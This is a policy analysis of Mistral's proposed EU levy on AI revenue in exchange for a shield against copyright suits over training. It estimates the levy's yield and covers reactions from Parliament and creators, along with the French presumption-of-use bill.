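Mensch insisted that the levy would not replace licensing agreements, and that licensing should expand "for usage beyond training". Mistral's existing partnership with AFP may be an example. The agency's daily output in six languages feeds Mistral's chatbot, according to MLex's *AFP and Mistral AI forge global partnership for conversational AI assistant*. To answer questions about today's news, a chatbot needs articles published after its model was trained, so news agencies and newspapers would still have articles to sell under the levy.

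Rightsholders would find it harder to sell training licences. An AI provider might pay for an archive that is not online, or for cleaner text than its crawler can collect, but it would have little reason to pay for web pages it could copy without risking a lawsuit. Mensch wrote that the fund would "complement, not crowd out" direct deals between creators and AI companies. His claim is plausible for fresh news, but the protection from lawsuits would probably shrink the market for training licences.

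### What Mistral stood to gain

The levy would cost Mistral fairly little. Mensch told the deputies that the company was aiming for €1 billion in revenue by the end of 2026 and made about 75% of its revenue in Europe. If all of its European revenue counted, Mistral would owe between €7.5 million and €11.25 million for a full year at that revenue. The amount would be lower if storage and engineering work were exempt. By comparison, Mistral was spending €1 billion on research and development in 2026.

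Mistral would, however, pay a larger share of its worldwide revenue than most American rivals. At a rate of 1%, it would pay 0.75% of that revenue, while a company that made a fifth of its sales in Europe would pay 0.2%. The levy itself therefore gives Mistral no advantage over those competitors.

Protection from copyright claims is worth much more to Mistral, which trains its models in Europe and has less money than its American rivals to fight or settle them.

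Mistral also says in the playbook that legal uncertainty complicates its contracts and customer relationships. Its customers include the bank BNP Paribas, the carmaker Stellantis and the French state's employment agency. Organisations like these probably want assurance that a court will not order their supplier to withdraw a model. A law that ended claims over training would let Mistral give them that assurance.

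The levy is number 20 of the playbook's 22 measures, under the heading "Ensure competitive training of frontier AI models in Europe". Other measures openly favour European companies, such as by giving them preference in public contracts for strategic technologies. Culture is a secondary reason for the levy in this document, although Mistral argues that Europe's creative industries would also benefit from legal certainty and investment.

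Mensch told the deputies that rules meant to protect European start-ups have never worked, because only large companies can afford to comply. The levy is consistent with this view if it replaces legal risk with a predictable payment. It would be less consistent if Mistral had to pay while courts were still deciding cases over memorised lyrics and pirated books.

### Complaints about Mistral's own training data

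In February 2026, a month before Mistral proposed the shield, the French news site Mediapart reported that the company had used copyrighted works, including "Harry Potter" and "The Little Prince", to train its AI. Mistral told AFP that it respects opt-outs and uses safeguards against including protected material. It said some of these works are "especially popular and duplicated many times online", which makes them hard to exclude completely, according to Columbia Gorge News.

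That explanation is technically plausible, because a developer can block known piracy sites and still collect chapters that fans have pasted into forums, or long quotations scattered over thousands of pages. But it is not an obvious legal defence. A court could find that Mistral had no lawful access to unauthorised copies, and Article 4 contains no exemption for works that are hard to filter out. Mensch's proposed legal shield would have spared Mistral that argument if it covered training already done.

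An earlier allegation concerned one of Mistral's co-founders. In December 2025, Mediapart alleged that Meta, where the co-founder worked before Mistral, had trained its models on millions of pirated books. OECD's *Meta and Mistral AI Cofounder Implicated in Massive Copyright Infringement* (2025), an AI incident database entry that collects press coverage of the investigation, says the problem "potentially" extends to Mistral 7B, one of Mistral's models. Because the entry relies on press reports, it is weak evidence about how Mistral obtained its own data.

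The two allegations help explain why Mistral wants a shield rather than clearer rules about proof. They don't show that the levy is bad policy, since other providers face similar claims and would receive the same protection. In November 2026, Mistral was still opposing a French bill that would introduce a presumption of use, according to Satellifacts' *PPL Darcos / IA et droit d'auteur* (2026). Under that bill, a provider in Mistral's position might have to prove that it had not used a given book, whereas the shield would protect it either way.

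### What the article left open

Mensch called his proposal a starting point and invited creators, rightholders, policymakers and other developers to discuss it. That may explain why he left out several terms that would determine who benefits.

If the shield covered only future training, companies would remain liable for the copying used to train their current models, and Mistral would get no protection from the claims it faced in March 2026. If it also covered past training, rightholders would lose claims they may already have, without any individual compensation. A legislature could charge separately for past training, perhaps through a one-off payment, but the published terms of Mensch's proposal include only an annual share of revenue.

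An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download and run. Mistral became known for such models, and many Chinese developers release them too. A developer that gives a model away and sells nothing in Europe has no European revenue to levy, even if thousands of European companies use the model. The levy would then miss some of the Chinese competitors that Mensch complained about. It is also unclear whether such a developer would get the shield for free, or whether a cloud company that charges European customers to run the model would have to pay instead.

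Mensch wanted the fund to be central and European, but the playbook doesn't specify who would run it. The Commission, member states, or a board that includes rightholders and AI companies could do so. The administrator would have to decide how much goes to film, music, books and news, whether small countries get a guaranteed share, and whether an American author living in Berlin could apply. France's experience with the CNM suggests that the rules should also state whether governments may keep part of the money.

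## How much the levy would raise and who would bear it

Each provider would pay a percentage of the revenue it earns from AI models in the EU. Mistral has suggested a rate of 1 to 1.5%. The revenue is harder to establish, because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to publish its EU sales, and the two companies count their worldwide sales differently.

### An estimate for three providers

OpenAI's revenue was $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI sees quarterly revenue rise by nearly 50% to $10bn*. Anthropic reported $16.956 billion for the same quarter in its stock-market filing, according to *Anthropic*, a company profile by the research firm Sacra. Multiplied by four, these figures give $40 billion and $67.8 billion a year, or about €35.6 billion and €60.4 billion at the exchange rate used in The Irish Times' *OpenAI tells investors revenue run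 rate is $20bn below earlier indication* (2026), which converts $70 billion to €62.36 billion. For Mistral, the table uses the company's target of €1 billion by the end of 2026.

| Provider | Annual revenue | EU share | Levy at 1% | Levy at 1.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | €35.6bn | 20% (assumed) | €71m | €107m |
| Anthropic | €60.4bn | 20% (assumed) | €121m | €181m |
| Mistral | €1bn | 75% | €7.5m | €11m |
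| Total | | | about €200m | about €300m |

The 20% is a guess, but the EU's share of Anthropic's 2025 revenue was probably well below a third. 东方财富网's *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026), a Chinese news report on the filing, says about a third came from all markets outside the United States, which include Britain, Japan and India. The EU's share may have grown since. TipRanks' *Anthropic Ramps Up European Expansion as French Say Oui to Claude AI* quotes the company as calling Europe, the Middle East and Africa its fastest-growing region. Mistral's 75% is for Europe as a whole, so it slightly overstates the EU share.

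If the two American companies made 10% of their sales in the EU, the total would be about €104 million at a 1% rate and €155 million at 1.5%. If they made 30% there, the totals would be about €296 million and €443 million. Each additional percentage point of sales made in the EU would add roughly €10 million a year at the 1% rate.

The table omits Google, Microsoft, Meta and the Chinese developers, so a real levy would raise more. It would still be unlikely to reach €1 billion. Raising that much at a 1% rate would require €100 billion of EU revenue, slightly more than OpenAI and Anthropic together earn worldwide. The €200 million in the table is less than French private copying levies raise each year.

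The yield would also be volatile. Anthropic's 2025 revenue was $4.585 billion, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*. Under the same assumptions, it would have owed about €8 million, compared with €121 million at its late-2026 pace. OpenAI's sales, by contrast, stopped growing in the autumn, and Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, reports that they were 20% lower than the company had hoped. A fund that promises money to films several years ahead would need reserves.

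Price cuts would also reduce the amount the levy raises. Anthropic estimates that cheaper models lowered its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to Sacra. The fund would have received less from those sales, even though Anthropic had copied no fewer works.

### When a cloud company makes the sale

In September 2026, news outlets put OpenAI's annualised revenue, its recent sales projected over a full year, at $70 billion. In October the reported figure fell to $50 billion, although OpenAI had not lost any revenue from customers. *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) attributes the difference to sales through cloud companies, which resell AI models to their own customers.

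Suppose a customer pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud company, which keeps $20. Anthropic would record $100 of revenue and list the cloud company's cut as an expense. For certain partner sales, OpenAI would record only the $80 it receives. American accounting rules allow both methods. The $70 billion figure was meant to show investors what OpenAI's sales would look like under Anthropic's method.

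A 1% levy based on company accounts would therefore cost Anthropic $1 and OpenAI 80 cents for the same sale. If the EU made up 20% of OpenAI's sales, the company would owe €89 million in total on the lower figure and €125 million on the higher one. The choice of figure matters even more for Anthropic, since 东方财富网 reports that about 47% of its 2025 sales went through partners such as Amazon and Google.

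Lawmakers could avoid this by counting what the final customer pays, whoever sends the invoice. They would then have to make cloud companies report those sales, because the AI company may not know where the customers are. If the law relied on company accounts instead, Anthropic could reduce its levy by rewriting its reseller contracts so that it recorded only its own share.

Even when the customer is known, it can be hard to decide how much of its spending counts as European. If BMW, which uses Claude, bought access in Munich for engineers in Germany and South Carolina, the levy could apply to the whole contract or only to the German part. Taxing by the buyer's address is simpler, but it would encourage multinationals to buy AI through an office outside the EU.

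### Bundles, free services and open-weight models

Google can build its Gemini models into Search, its Workspace office software, Android and Chrome, so much of its AI revenue comes from part of the price of other products or from advertising beside AI-written answers. If an office subscription costs €10 a month without AI and €13 with it, €3 is a reasonable measure of the AI revenue. But once the company sells only the €13 version, there is no price without AI to compare it with.

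If the law counted all the revenue of any product that contains AI, Google would owe a levy on most of its search advertising. Axel Voss's flat fee had the same problem. If the law counted only AI that customers pay for separately, a company could reduce its levy by no longer charging for AI separately. A cruder compromise is to count a fixed proportion of a product's revenue, as France already does with 34% of streaming services' advertising income. The authorities could also multiply the number of tokens a bundled product uses by the price the provider charges developers for them. This would work for Gemini, which developers can buy directly, but not for a model that its maker never sells on its own.

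Free services raise a similar problem. ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users in August 2026, most of whom presumably paid nothing. Its advertising has reached $3 billion in annualised revenue, according to *오픈AI, 11월 기준 연환산 매출 내부 목표보다 20% 낮아* (박, 2026). If a fifth of that came from the EU and the law counted advertising, OpenAI would owe about another €5 million at 1%. Users of a free service without advertising would add nothing to the levy, however much they used it.

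Other companies can make money from an open-weight model that its developer gives away. Cursor, a coding tool company, built its Composer 2.5 model on Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot released openly. A levy on Moonshot would miss Cursor's subscription revenue, while a levy on Cursor would make it pay for Moonshot's use of European works to train the original model. Charging Cursor may be acceptable, because it profits from those works too and is easier to collect from.

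Cloud hosting is harder to classify. Mistral itself sells an "AI Cloud" for training and running models. A customer could rent computers there to run a Chinese open-weight model, and Mistral would earn money from AI without supplying the model. If a bank ran the same model on its own machines, no one would make a sale.

### Settlements, licences and estimated losses

Anthropic's €1.3 billion settlement with book authors equals roughly 11 years of the levy it would owe at 1% under the assumptions above. The settlement covered about half a million books, at around $3,000 each, that Anthropic had downloaded from pirate libraries. The amount is a poor guide to the market value of training, because American law allows very high damages for piracy. But it shows that the levy would be cheap for a provider facing similar claims in Europe, if the shield covered pirated copies.

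Licences are a better comparison, although companies seldom publish their terms. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2024 that OpenAI's deal with News Corp could be worth more than $250 million over five years, partly in credits for OpenAI's services. That is about €45 million a year for one publishing group, or more than 60% of what OpenAI would pay for all of European culture under a 1% levy. The Journal reported in 2025 that Amazon had agreed to pay The New York Times $20–25 million a year. Both deals also let the AI company show the publisher's journalism to users, which Mensch's levy would not cover, so only part of the price is for training.

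The published estimates of creators' losses, which were commissioned by organisations that represent rightholders, are much larger than the levy. A study that CISAC commissioned from the consultancy PMP Strategy in 2024 forecast that generative AI would cost music and audiovisual creators €22 billion worldwide over the five years to 2028. Another, which GEMA and its French counterpart SACEM commissioned from the research firm Goldmedia, forecast that music creators in Germany and France alone would lose €950 million in 2028. Even if the fund spent all of the €200 million in the table on those creators, it would replace about a fifth of that loss.

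Both studies forecast losses years ahead, before anyone could know how far audiences would accept AI-made work, and both had sponsors with an interest in a high figure. They also mostly measure income lost to competition from AI-made work rather than the value of training data. For example, a composer who loses a commission because an advertiser uses an AI-generated tune would lose it even if the AI company had licensed every song it trained on. The estimates are therefore a weak basis for setting a rate for training. They do suggest that 1% would be far too little if the aim were to make up for what creators might lose to AI.

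### Would customers or providers pay?

The provider would pay the levy into the fund but could recover some of it from customers. If Anthropic passed on all of a 1% levy, its $20 monthly subscription would cost 20 cents more. Spotify told French subscribers to expect higher prices because of a levy of similar size.

Providers can pass on a cost more easily when their competitors face it too, since customers gain nothing by switching. Most of this levy might therefore end up in European prices. However, customers who can run an open-weight model themselves could avoid the levy. Large businesses can do this more easily than people who pay for a chatbot, so providers may absorb more of the cost for large businesses. Competition is already pushing prices down, and Sacra describes aggressive cuts in what OpenAI charges developers. A 1% levy would be hard to notice among changes of that size.

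Some of the money would come from taxpayers. France's state employment agency is a Mistral customer, so if Mistral raised its prices by 1%, the agency would in effect pay into the culture fund from its budget.

Rightholders could also bear part of the cost, because the shield might lead providers to stop buying training licences from publishers. European Business Magazine's *Mistral Wants to Pay Europe for Its Content* calls the levy a trivial cost compared with litigation or thousands of individual licences, though it gives no sums. The settlement and the News Corp deal support that judgement for large American providers. A company that paid €71 million into the fund and saved €100 million on licences would gain €29 million at the expense of the publishers it used to pay.

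### Does an equal percentage create a level playing field?

Charging the same rate to companies that sell the same kind of product would at least avoid adding to the "competitive disadvantage" that Mensch describes in *AI companies should pay a content levy in Europe*. The levy would still burden some of them more than others, because it applies to revenue rather than profit.

Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026. If 20% of its sales were in the EU, a 1% levy on those sales would have taken about $23 million, or 2.4% of that profit. In the third quarter, the company made an operating loss of $567 million but would have owed more, about $34 million, because its sales had grown. OpenAI would have owed about $20 million for that quarter, when its operating loss was $13.5 billion, according to Landymore. For companies that spend on this scale, the levy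 is too small to affect the outcome of competition.

The levy could matter more to a small company with thin margins. Suppose a start-up has €10 million in EU revenue and makes a profit of €200,000. At 1.5%, it would owe €150,000, three quarters of its profit. A larger rival with the same EU revenue but a €3 million profit would lose only a twentieth of that profit. Exempting the first few million euros of revenue would solve much of this problem at little cost to the fund, since nearly all the estimated money comes from two companies.

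Larger providers would also pay more for the same legal protection. Anthropic would pay about 16 times as much as Mistral, although both train on much the same web content. This is fair if the levy should reflect what companies can afford or how much they earn from European customers, but it gives Mistral a large discount if the levy is meant to be a price for copying.

The definition of revenue is the bigger threat to Mensch's level playing field. OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral earn most of their money by selling access to AI, so the revenue subject to a levy would be easy to identify. Google can build its models into products people already buy and fund them from one of the world's largest advertising businesses. If the law counted only separately priced AI, Mistral could pay the levy on nearly all its European sales, while Google paid it on a small part of the revenue its models generate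 in Europe.

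## How Parliament and creators answered

On 10 March 2026, ten days before Mensch's article appeared, members of the European Parliament (MEPs) voted 460 to 71, with 88 abstentions, to adopt a resolution on how AI companies should pay for copyrighted works. The resolution, *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (European Parliament, 2026), calls for licences that rightholders can refuse and rejects a single payment covering everything.

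The resolution has no legal force. Normally only the European Commission can propose EU legislation, and MEPs can ask it to draft a law but cannot require it to. But they must approve changes to EU copyright law, so a liability shield like Mensch's would need the support of many MEPs who had just voted for something very different.

### Parliament's case against a flat-rate payment

Axel Voss, the MEP responsible for the text, suggested a flat fee in his 2025 draft, but in the final version Parliament opposes any framework that gives providers a "global licence" for training "in exchange for a flat-rate payment". "Global" seems to mean covering everyone's works at once. MEPs wanted rightholders and providers to negotiate in good faith and set prices that reflect what particular works are worth.

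Mistral could argue that this does not apply to its levy, because the sentence comes in a paragraph about past use, the levy would rise with a provider's revenue, and providers would get protection from lawsuits rather than a licence. But Voss's flat fee was also a percentage of revenue, and a provider that nobody can sue over training does not need a licence. Elsewhere in the resolution, Parliament insisted that rightholders must stay free to decide whether to license their works for AI, and at what price. Mensch's proposal would take both decisions away from them for training on the open web.

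Parliament would rather deal with foreign competition by applying EU copyright rules to every generative AI model on the EU market, wherever the developer trained it, and keeping out models that do not comply. American and Chinese companies would then have to follow European rules, whereas Mensch's shield would exempt all AI companies from some of them. Parliament's version would be much harder to enforce. MEPs say there is evidence that providers widely ignore opt-outs and use pirated sources. If they are right, strict enforcement could remove most leading models from the European market, and it is doubtful that any regulator would do that.

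For future training, Parliament asked the Commission to help set up voluntary collective licences, sector by sector. For example, a music collecting society would agree terms with providers on behalf of the songwriters who chose to take part. Individual creators and small companies should also have access to these agreements, and providers would have to respect a rightholder's refusal. The EU's intellectual property office could list excluded works in a few standard machine-readable formats to make refusals easier to find. Refusals that rightholders had already expressed would stay valid.

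MEPs also asked the Commission to examine whether providers could pay immediately for works they have already used, where a licensing market could not yet develop. They did not suggest an amount or a method. Nobody can negotiate a price for each of the billions of pages that crawlers have copied, so a quick payment for past use would have to rely on a formula. That formula would probably be similar to the flat rate that Parliament opposes in the same paragraph.

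Paul Keller has a similar complaint about the plan for future licences. In Open Future's *Copyright, AI, and the Limits of Voluntary Licensing* (2026), written on the day of the vote, he points out that Parliament recommends voluntary collective licensing roughly four times without settling who would pay, how to calculate the amounts or who would receive the money.

Like Mensch, MEPs find the opt-out "often impractical" and want payments from AI companies to help finance European art. They also urged the Commission to explore compensation from providers that demonstrably divert readers and revenue from news sites, and this compensation need not depend on proof of copying. So Parliament objects to a compulsory payment that replaces the rightholder's decision, but not to every compulsory payment.

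Voss and Mensch both promised "legal certainty", but they meant different things. ITPro quotes Voss as saying that developers would know which content they could use and how to license it. Under Mensch's plan, developers would be certain that nobody could sue them for training on web material. On the day of the vote, the EPP Group's *Clear rules for AI training on creative works* (2026) quoted Voss as saying that creators are entitled to "transparency, legal certainty and fair compensation".

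Cultural organisations welcomed the result. ECSA (2026), which represents European composers and songwriters, praised the "long-overdue, democratic debate" behind it and urged the Commission to act on the recommendations. Szczepanski (2026) concluded in *AI and copyright* that MEPs had sided with the cultural sector against the arguments of technology companies. When Mensch proposed his levy, Parliament had already backed something that the people he hoped to win over liked better.

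### Was the Commission "tending to agree"?

The subheading of ITPro's report on the levy says the European Commission "is tending to agree" with Mensch, but nothing in the article supports this. The article cites nobody at the Commission, only Parliament's vote, so the subheading seems to confuse the two institutions. It would be misleading even if it had named Parliament, because the article does not present the vote as support for the levy. The article describes the EU as moving towards paying individual creators, which Mensch's fund would not do, and mentions that MEPs rejected a flat-rate licence.

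The European Commission set out its position that spring in a written reply to Parliament, *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026). The reply is undated, but the Commission still expected a code of practice to come out in early June when it was written. It does not mention a levy, a cultural fund or Mensch. The Commission promised to explore "the need for new measures to facilitate the conclusion of licences", with payment that respects each work, "including its market value". This language is closer to Parliament's position than to Mensch's, because a levy that charges the same percentage whatever a provider copies is not tied to the market value of any particular work.

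The Commission was noncommittal on the flat-rate payment. Its reply covers the paragraph in which Parliament opposed such a payment, but neither endorses that opposition nor takes up the request for immediate payment for past use. In May the Commission opened a consultation partly on AI licensing, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission explores targeted changes to EU rules*. The Commission had not ruled out a levy by the end of the spring, but there is no sign that it favoured one.

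### Reactions to the levy

The French music industry's first response was mixed. On the day Mensch's article came out, Torregano reported that Sacem, the collecting society for songwriters, composers and music publishers, had cautiously welcomed the idea. Producers wanted voluntary licences instead.

Four days later, on 24 March, Sacem signed a much harsher statement with 18 other French organisations. They included SGDL, which represents writers, and the main associations of book publishers, record producers, newspapers, film producers and photographers. In SGDL's *Preuve d'utilisation des contenus culturels et informationnels par les IA* (2026), the signatories dismissed a "compensatory contribution" as completely illusory in practice and said it would violate intellectual property and bypass the principles of authorisation, remuneration and transparency in EU law.

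The statement does not name Mistral and was written mainly to support a French bill on the presumption of use. But given its date, the signatories probably had Mensch's levy in mind.

Sacem's two positions may be compatible, since it could welcome an AI company's offer to pay and still dislike the terms. Collecting societies also have their own reason to prefer licensing, because a central European fund that gives grants for new work would leave them with much less to do. Sacem Luxembourg's *Generative AI & Copyright* (2026), a presentation on Parliament's vote, describes collective management as an "efficient and balanced framework for AI licensing".

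Mensch had invited other AI developers to join the discussion, but none of his larger competitors appears to have responded publicly that spring. They had little reason to, because an American provider would be volunteering to pay for protection it may think it does not need, at least for models it trains in the United States.

Among independent experts, the Portuguese lawyer Branco addressed the plan most directly. Her opinion piece of 22 April, *Of Works and Prompts* (Branco, 2026), examines the levy's legal credibility, its practical limits and the strategy behind it. She shares Mensch's view of the competition and adds that Chinese laboratories train models faster and more cheaply.

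ITIF, a Washington think tank, and Keller also took positions on the underlying question, though neither was responding to Mensch. ITIF advised the Commission to resist "broad mandatory licensing for training data" and to act against AI outputs that reproduce or replace protected works. It argues that learning from a work and copying it raise different problems, and this argument would probably count against a levy on training too. Keller, by contrast, renewed his call for a levy on AI revenue and wanted part of the proceeds to pay for public AI infrastructure.

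### Would creators lose the power to refuse?

If Mensch's liability shield overrides opt-outs, as he presumably intended, a newspaper could no longer sue a provider that ignored its opt-out. European Business Magazine calls this arrangement a "compulsory purchase order" and argues that it turns a property right into a tax.

Refusal also matters to people who are not seeking payment. An illustrator may not want to help train a model that imitates her style, at any price. A news site may not want to supply a chatbot that competes with it for readers. No fund can compensate either of them, because they want their work left out.

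Defenders of the levy can reply that many creators would lose a right they can hardly use, because refusing permission already works so badly on the open web. Keller adds that copyright has never given anyone "full control" over a work, because the law also protects other people's access to knowledge. He thinks a remuneration right strikes a better balance.

The reply is convincing in the case of an amateur whose poems circulate on dozens of forums, but much less so for a publisher that keeps its archive behind a paywall, because the publisher's refusal mostly works. The opt-out may also improve. The Commission is finishing a study of an EU registry that would identify works by digital fingerprints, short codes that software calculates from the content. A developer could then recognise a reserved photograph wherever its crawler found it. If this works, it will be harder to argue that the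 right to refuse should be abolished because nobody can enforce it.

Mensch could meet most of this objection by limiting the shield to providers that check such a registry. These providers would still pay the levy and need a licence to train on registered works, but rightholders could not sue them over copies that the registry failed to identify. This would give providers less certainty than Mensch asked for, but it would remove the claims that are hardest for a careful developer to avoid.

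### Should the money go to the people whose works were used?

Mensch's fund could give a grant to a film-maker whose work no AI provider had used, and nothing to a novelist whose books helped train a model. The French organisations believe this breaches the principle that creators are paid when others use their work. European Business Magazine adds that people other than the creators would decide how to divide the money.

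Simple arithmetic partly supports Mensch's proposal. Parliament puts employment in the EU's cultural and creative sector at around 8 million people. At a 1% rate, the three providers in the earlier estimate would together pay about €200 million a year, or about €25 per person before administrative costs. That is too little to support someone writing a book, but the same total could fund 10,000 grants of €20,000.

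Payments would vary widely around the average, though. If a newspaper group owned 0.1% of the relevant European text and the fund paid by volume, the group would receive €200,000 a year. Spending the fund on new work instead would therefore cost a typical individual very little but a large publisher a good deal, which may be one reason publishers' associations are so opposed to it. Campaigners usually defend individual payment as a help to struggling authors, but it would mostly benefit rightholders with big catalogues.

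Finding out what providers used is also a problem. The AI Act summary requires a large provider to list only the top 10% of the domains it scraped, and a small one the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. A poet's small personal website will almost certainly not be listed. Parliament proposes a complete, itemised record of every protected work. Keller thinks this much detail is probably unachievable, given how much content developers use.

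Individual payment does not need perfect records, however. Like the private copying levy, an AI levy could pay out part of its proceeds by estimate, for example according to how much text or music a rightholder has published online. Some people would get too much and others too little, but this would still address the objection better than Mensch's fund does, and the remaining proceeds could fund grants.

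### Is 1% too low?

European Business Magazine describes the levy as perhaps "a penny on the euro" of AI revenue, at a rate rightholders could not negotiate. MEPs had already objected to fixing the price of all works in advance. Some works are worth far more than others to a developer. A publisher's edited medical textbooks, for instance, may improve a model more than millions of product pages.

AI companies usually pay nothing today for unreserved works on the open web, which the mining exception probably covers, so a 1% levy would be an improvement for the rightholders. But rightholders who have reserved their works and can sell licences would earn less under the levy. Mensch's proposal treats the two groups alike, although only the second would give up something that buyers already pay for.

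Mensch called his terms a starting point, so the rate is the easiest part to change. At 5%, the lower end of Voss's range, the same three providers would owe about €1 billion a year on their European sales. A body of rightholders and AI companies could also negotiate the rate, much as a French commission sets private copying tariffs. That would bring back some of the bargaining Parliament wants, although rightholders would bargain as a group.

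Rightholders would be in a weak position, however, once the shield was in force. A provider that offers too little now risks a lawsuit, but the shield would remove that risk. Rightholders would then have to persuade politicians to raise the rate while some of the world's richest companies lobbied against it. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by making the shield expire after, say, five years unless they renewed it, which would give both sides a reason to negotiate.

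### Would the shield reward past copying?

Unnamed critics quoted by European Business Magazine called the levy a "get out of jail free card" because it would cheaply dispose of present and future lawsuits. That depends on whether the shield covers training that has already taken place, which Mensch left open. On a related matter, Parliament stated that new licence agreements do not make up for past unauthorised use.

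The levy would be most clearly unfair to AI companies that have already paid for licences. Suppose two providers each earn €1 billion a year from AI models in the EU. One has spent €50 million on licences, while the other copied the same works without permission. Under a 1% levy, both would pay €10 million a year and receive the same protection. The company that bought licences would have spent €50 million for nothing, and others would learn that they can profit by copying now and waiting for an amnesty.

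One argument for the shield is that old claims may be worth less than they seem. A rightholder must prove that a provider used the work, and European law normally does not govern copies made in the United States. An EU statute also could not cancel a claim under American law. Many creators will never sue, so a modest fund that pays out might be worth more to them than the right to do so.

This defence is of limited help to Mistral. Mistral trains its new models in France, so a retroactive shield is more likely to cancel European claims about its own training than about that of its American rivals. The large American settlement with book authors also shows that past copying can be expensive when claimants have evidence and can sue together. A shield that covered only future training would avoid most of the objection. Lawmakers could deal with older copying separately, through the payment for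 past use that Parliament asked the Commission to examine.

### Would a levy undercut licensing?

The French organisations want a market in voluntary licences and think a compulsory contribution would hinder it. They blame the current lack of licences on an imbalance of power, which they expect the presumption of use to correct.

Keller also blames unequal bargaining power, but he draws a different conclusion. He argues that the law already allows rightholders to negotiate collective licences, but that developers have little reason to buy them because training on publicly available content carries limited legal risk. Even if voluntary licensing grows, he expects it to favour the largest and best-organised rightholders and leave out individual creators and small publications.

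The cost of contracts supports him on that last point. Suppose a photographer's 300 online pictures are worth €5 to a developer, but finding her, agreeing terms and sending the money costs €50. Neither side would bother with a licence. The same applies to millions of bloggers, illustrators and amateur musicians, so most of the web will never have individual licences, whatever the law says about consent.

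Collective licences reduce the amount of negotiation but do not eliminate it. A provider that needed one contract for each of five sectors in each of 27 countries would have to negotiate 135, and it would still have no licence from rightholders who had not joined a collecting society. Parliament suggests a rule for the use of news in chatbot answers that could solve this second problem. The law could presume that a society represents every rightholder in its field, while allowing anyone to license individually instead. If extended to training, this rule would cover small rightholders without taking away their right to refuse.

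Such a rule would still depend on providers wanting to sign. Keller says they buy few licences because they have little to fear from the courts. Mensch's shield would remove what fear they have. Keller's analysis is therefore a good argument for some compulsory payment, but it also suggests that Mensch's levy would damage the market for training licences. That undermines his reply that the fund would complement direct deals, at least for training.

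Mensch and Parliament disagree over the levy but are closer on uses after training. MEPs want providers to obtain express consent before their systems draw on news articles to answer questions, and Mensch's shield does not appear to cover such uses. That helps newspapers more than novelists, because people are more likely to need a chatbot to look up the day's news than a novel.

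## The French bill that Mistral opposed

Senator Laure Darcos and five colleagues from several parties introduced a French bill on 12 December 2025 that would make lawsuits over AI training easier to win, whereas Mensch's levy would end them. The culture and economy ministries had launched talks between rightholders and AI providers that June, but the two sides found no common solution, according to the Sénat's *Présomption d'utilisation des contenus culturels par les fournisseurs d'IA*.

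The bill addresses AI providers' secrecy about their training data, and the levy would leave that secrecy in place. The bill and the levy became competing proposals in France because cultural organisations campaigned for the bill and Mistral offered the levy instead.

### What the bill would change

The bill has a single article. In a civil dispute, a court would have to assume that the provider of an AI model or system used a protected work if some indication makes this plausible, unless the provider proves otherwise. The indication would have to relate to the system's development, deployment or output. Under the version in the Sénat's *Proposition de loi relative à l’instauration d’une présomption d’utilisation des contenus culturels* (2026), the rule would also apply to pending lawsuits.

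The Conseil d'Etat, France's highest administrative court, also advises the government and parliament on draft laws. Its *Avis sur une proposition de loi* (2026) lists examples of what could count as an indication: a system's answers, technical analyses, scientific articles, a provider's public statements, or facts that emerge in other lawsuits, including foreign ones. A single indication is enough. American courts can force companies to disclose internal documents, so a French publisher could benefit from evidence that American authors obtained about the same model.

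The presumption covers only whether the provider used a work, not whether the use was legal. The provider can still argue that the mining exception in Article 4 allowed it.

### A novelist's lawsuit

Suppose a French novelist has written a crime series about a retired lighthouse keeper. A chatbot can write new stories about the keeper that include her dog's name and a family secret that appears only in the last chapter of the third novel. The novelist sues the provider for copying her books to train the model.

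Without the presumption, the novelist has to prove that the provider copied her novels. The chatbot's answers help, because French judges may already infer a fact from serious, precise and consistent evidence. But the provider can reply that its crawler may have found the same details in reviews or on fan forums. She cannot inspect the training data, and the public summary probably does not list the site the books came from. She can ask the court to appoint an expert, but she loses if the expert cannot tell whether the dataset contained her novels.

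Under the presumption, she shows the court the same answers. If the judge finds it plausible that the provider used her novels, the provider has to prove that it did not. The provider could let an expert search the dataset for sentences from the books, and it could point to the reviews that mention the dog and the secret. If the expert cannot reach a conclusion, the provider loses on this point.

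The provider can still argue that Article 4 permitted the copying, and the novelist can answer that she had opted out or that the provider used a pirated copy. *How could the presumption of use of cultural content by AI providers* (2026), an article by the French law firm Dreyfus, lists a licence or a valid exception among the ways to rebut the presumption. Strictly speaking, these are defences rather than rebuttals, since a provider that relies on a licence admits that it used the work.

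Her evidence would be weaker if the chatbot only imitated her style. Emmanuel Maurel, the deputy in charge of the bill in the National Assembly, thinks even imitation of style could trigger the presumption. Maurel (2026), in *Rapport fait au nom de la commission des affaires culturelles*, gives the example of AI images in the style of the Japanese animation studio Ghibli. Jean Bodart, a deputy whose group supported the bill, objected that a model can learn a style without processing the author's own works. He is right, and if a judge accepted style alone, any famous author could trigger the presumption very easily.

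### Can a provider prove that it did not use a book?

Providers say that the bill demands an impossible proof, because a single copy shows that a dataset contains a novel, while showing that it does not means ruling out a copy anywhere among billions of pages. The lawyer Alexandre Rudoni makes this argument in Journal du Net's *Présomption d'utilisation* (2026) and predicts "copyright trolling", in which claimants sue on weak grounds, typically to extract a settlement.

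An expert could search the training dataset for exact or close matches to a few hundred unusual sentences from the novels. A language model's dataset is largely ordinary text, so the expert would not have to find a work among "billions of parameters", as Rudoni writes. This search is much easier than working out who owns every page in the dataset. If it found nothing, a court could reasonably conclude that the provider had not used the books.

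Only the provider can make this search possible. The Conseil d'Etat stresses that rightholders have no access to the training data and that a court can order an expert examination while protecting trade secrets. Béatrice Piron, a deputy who supported the bill against most of her group, said that providers need only keep a register of their data. The AI Act already requires providers of general-purpose models to document where their training data came from and how they selected it, but a record of whole datasets may not show whether a particular novel is in them.

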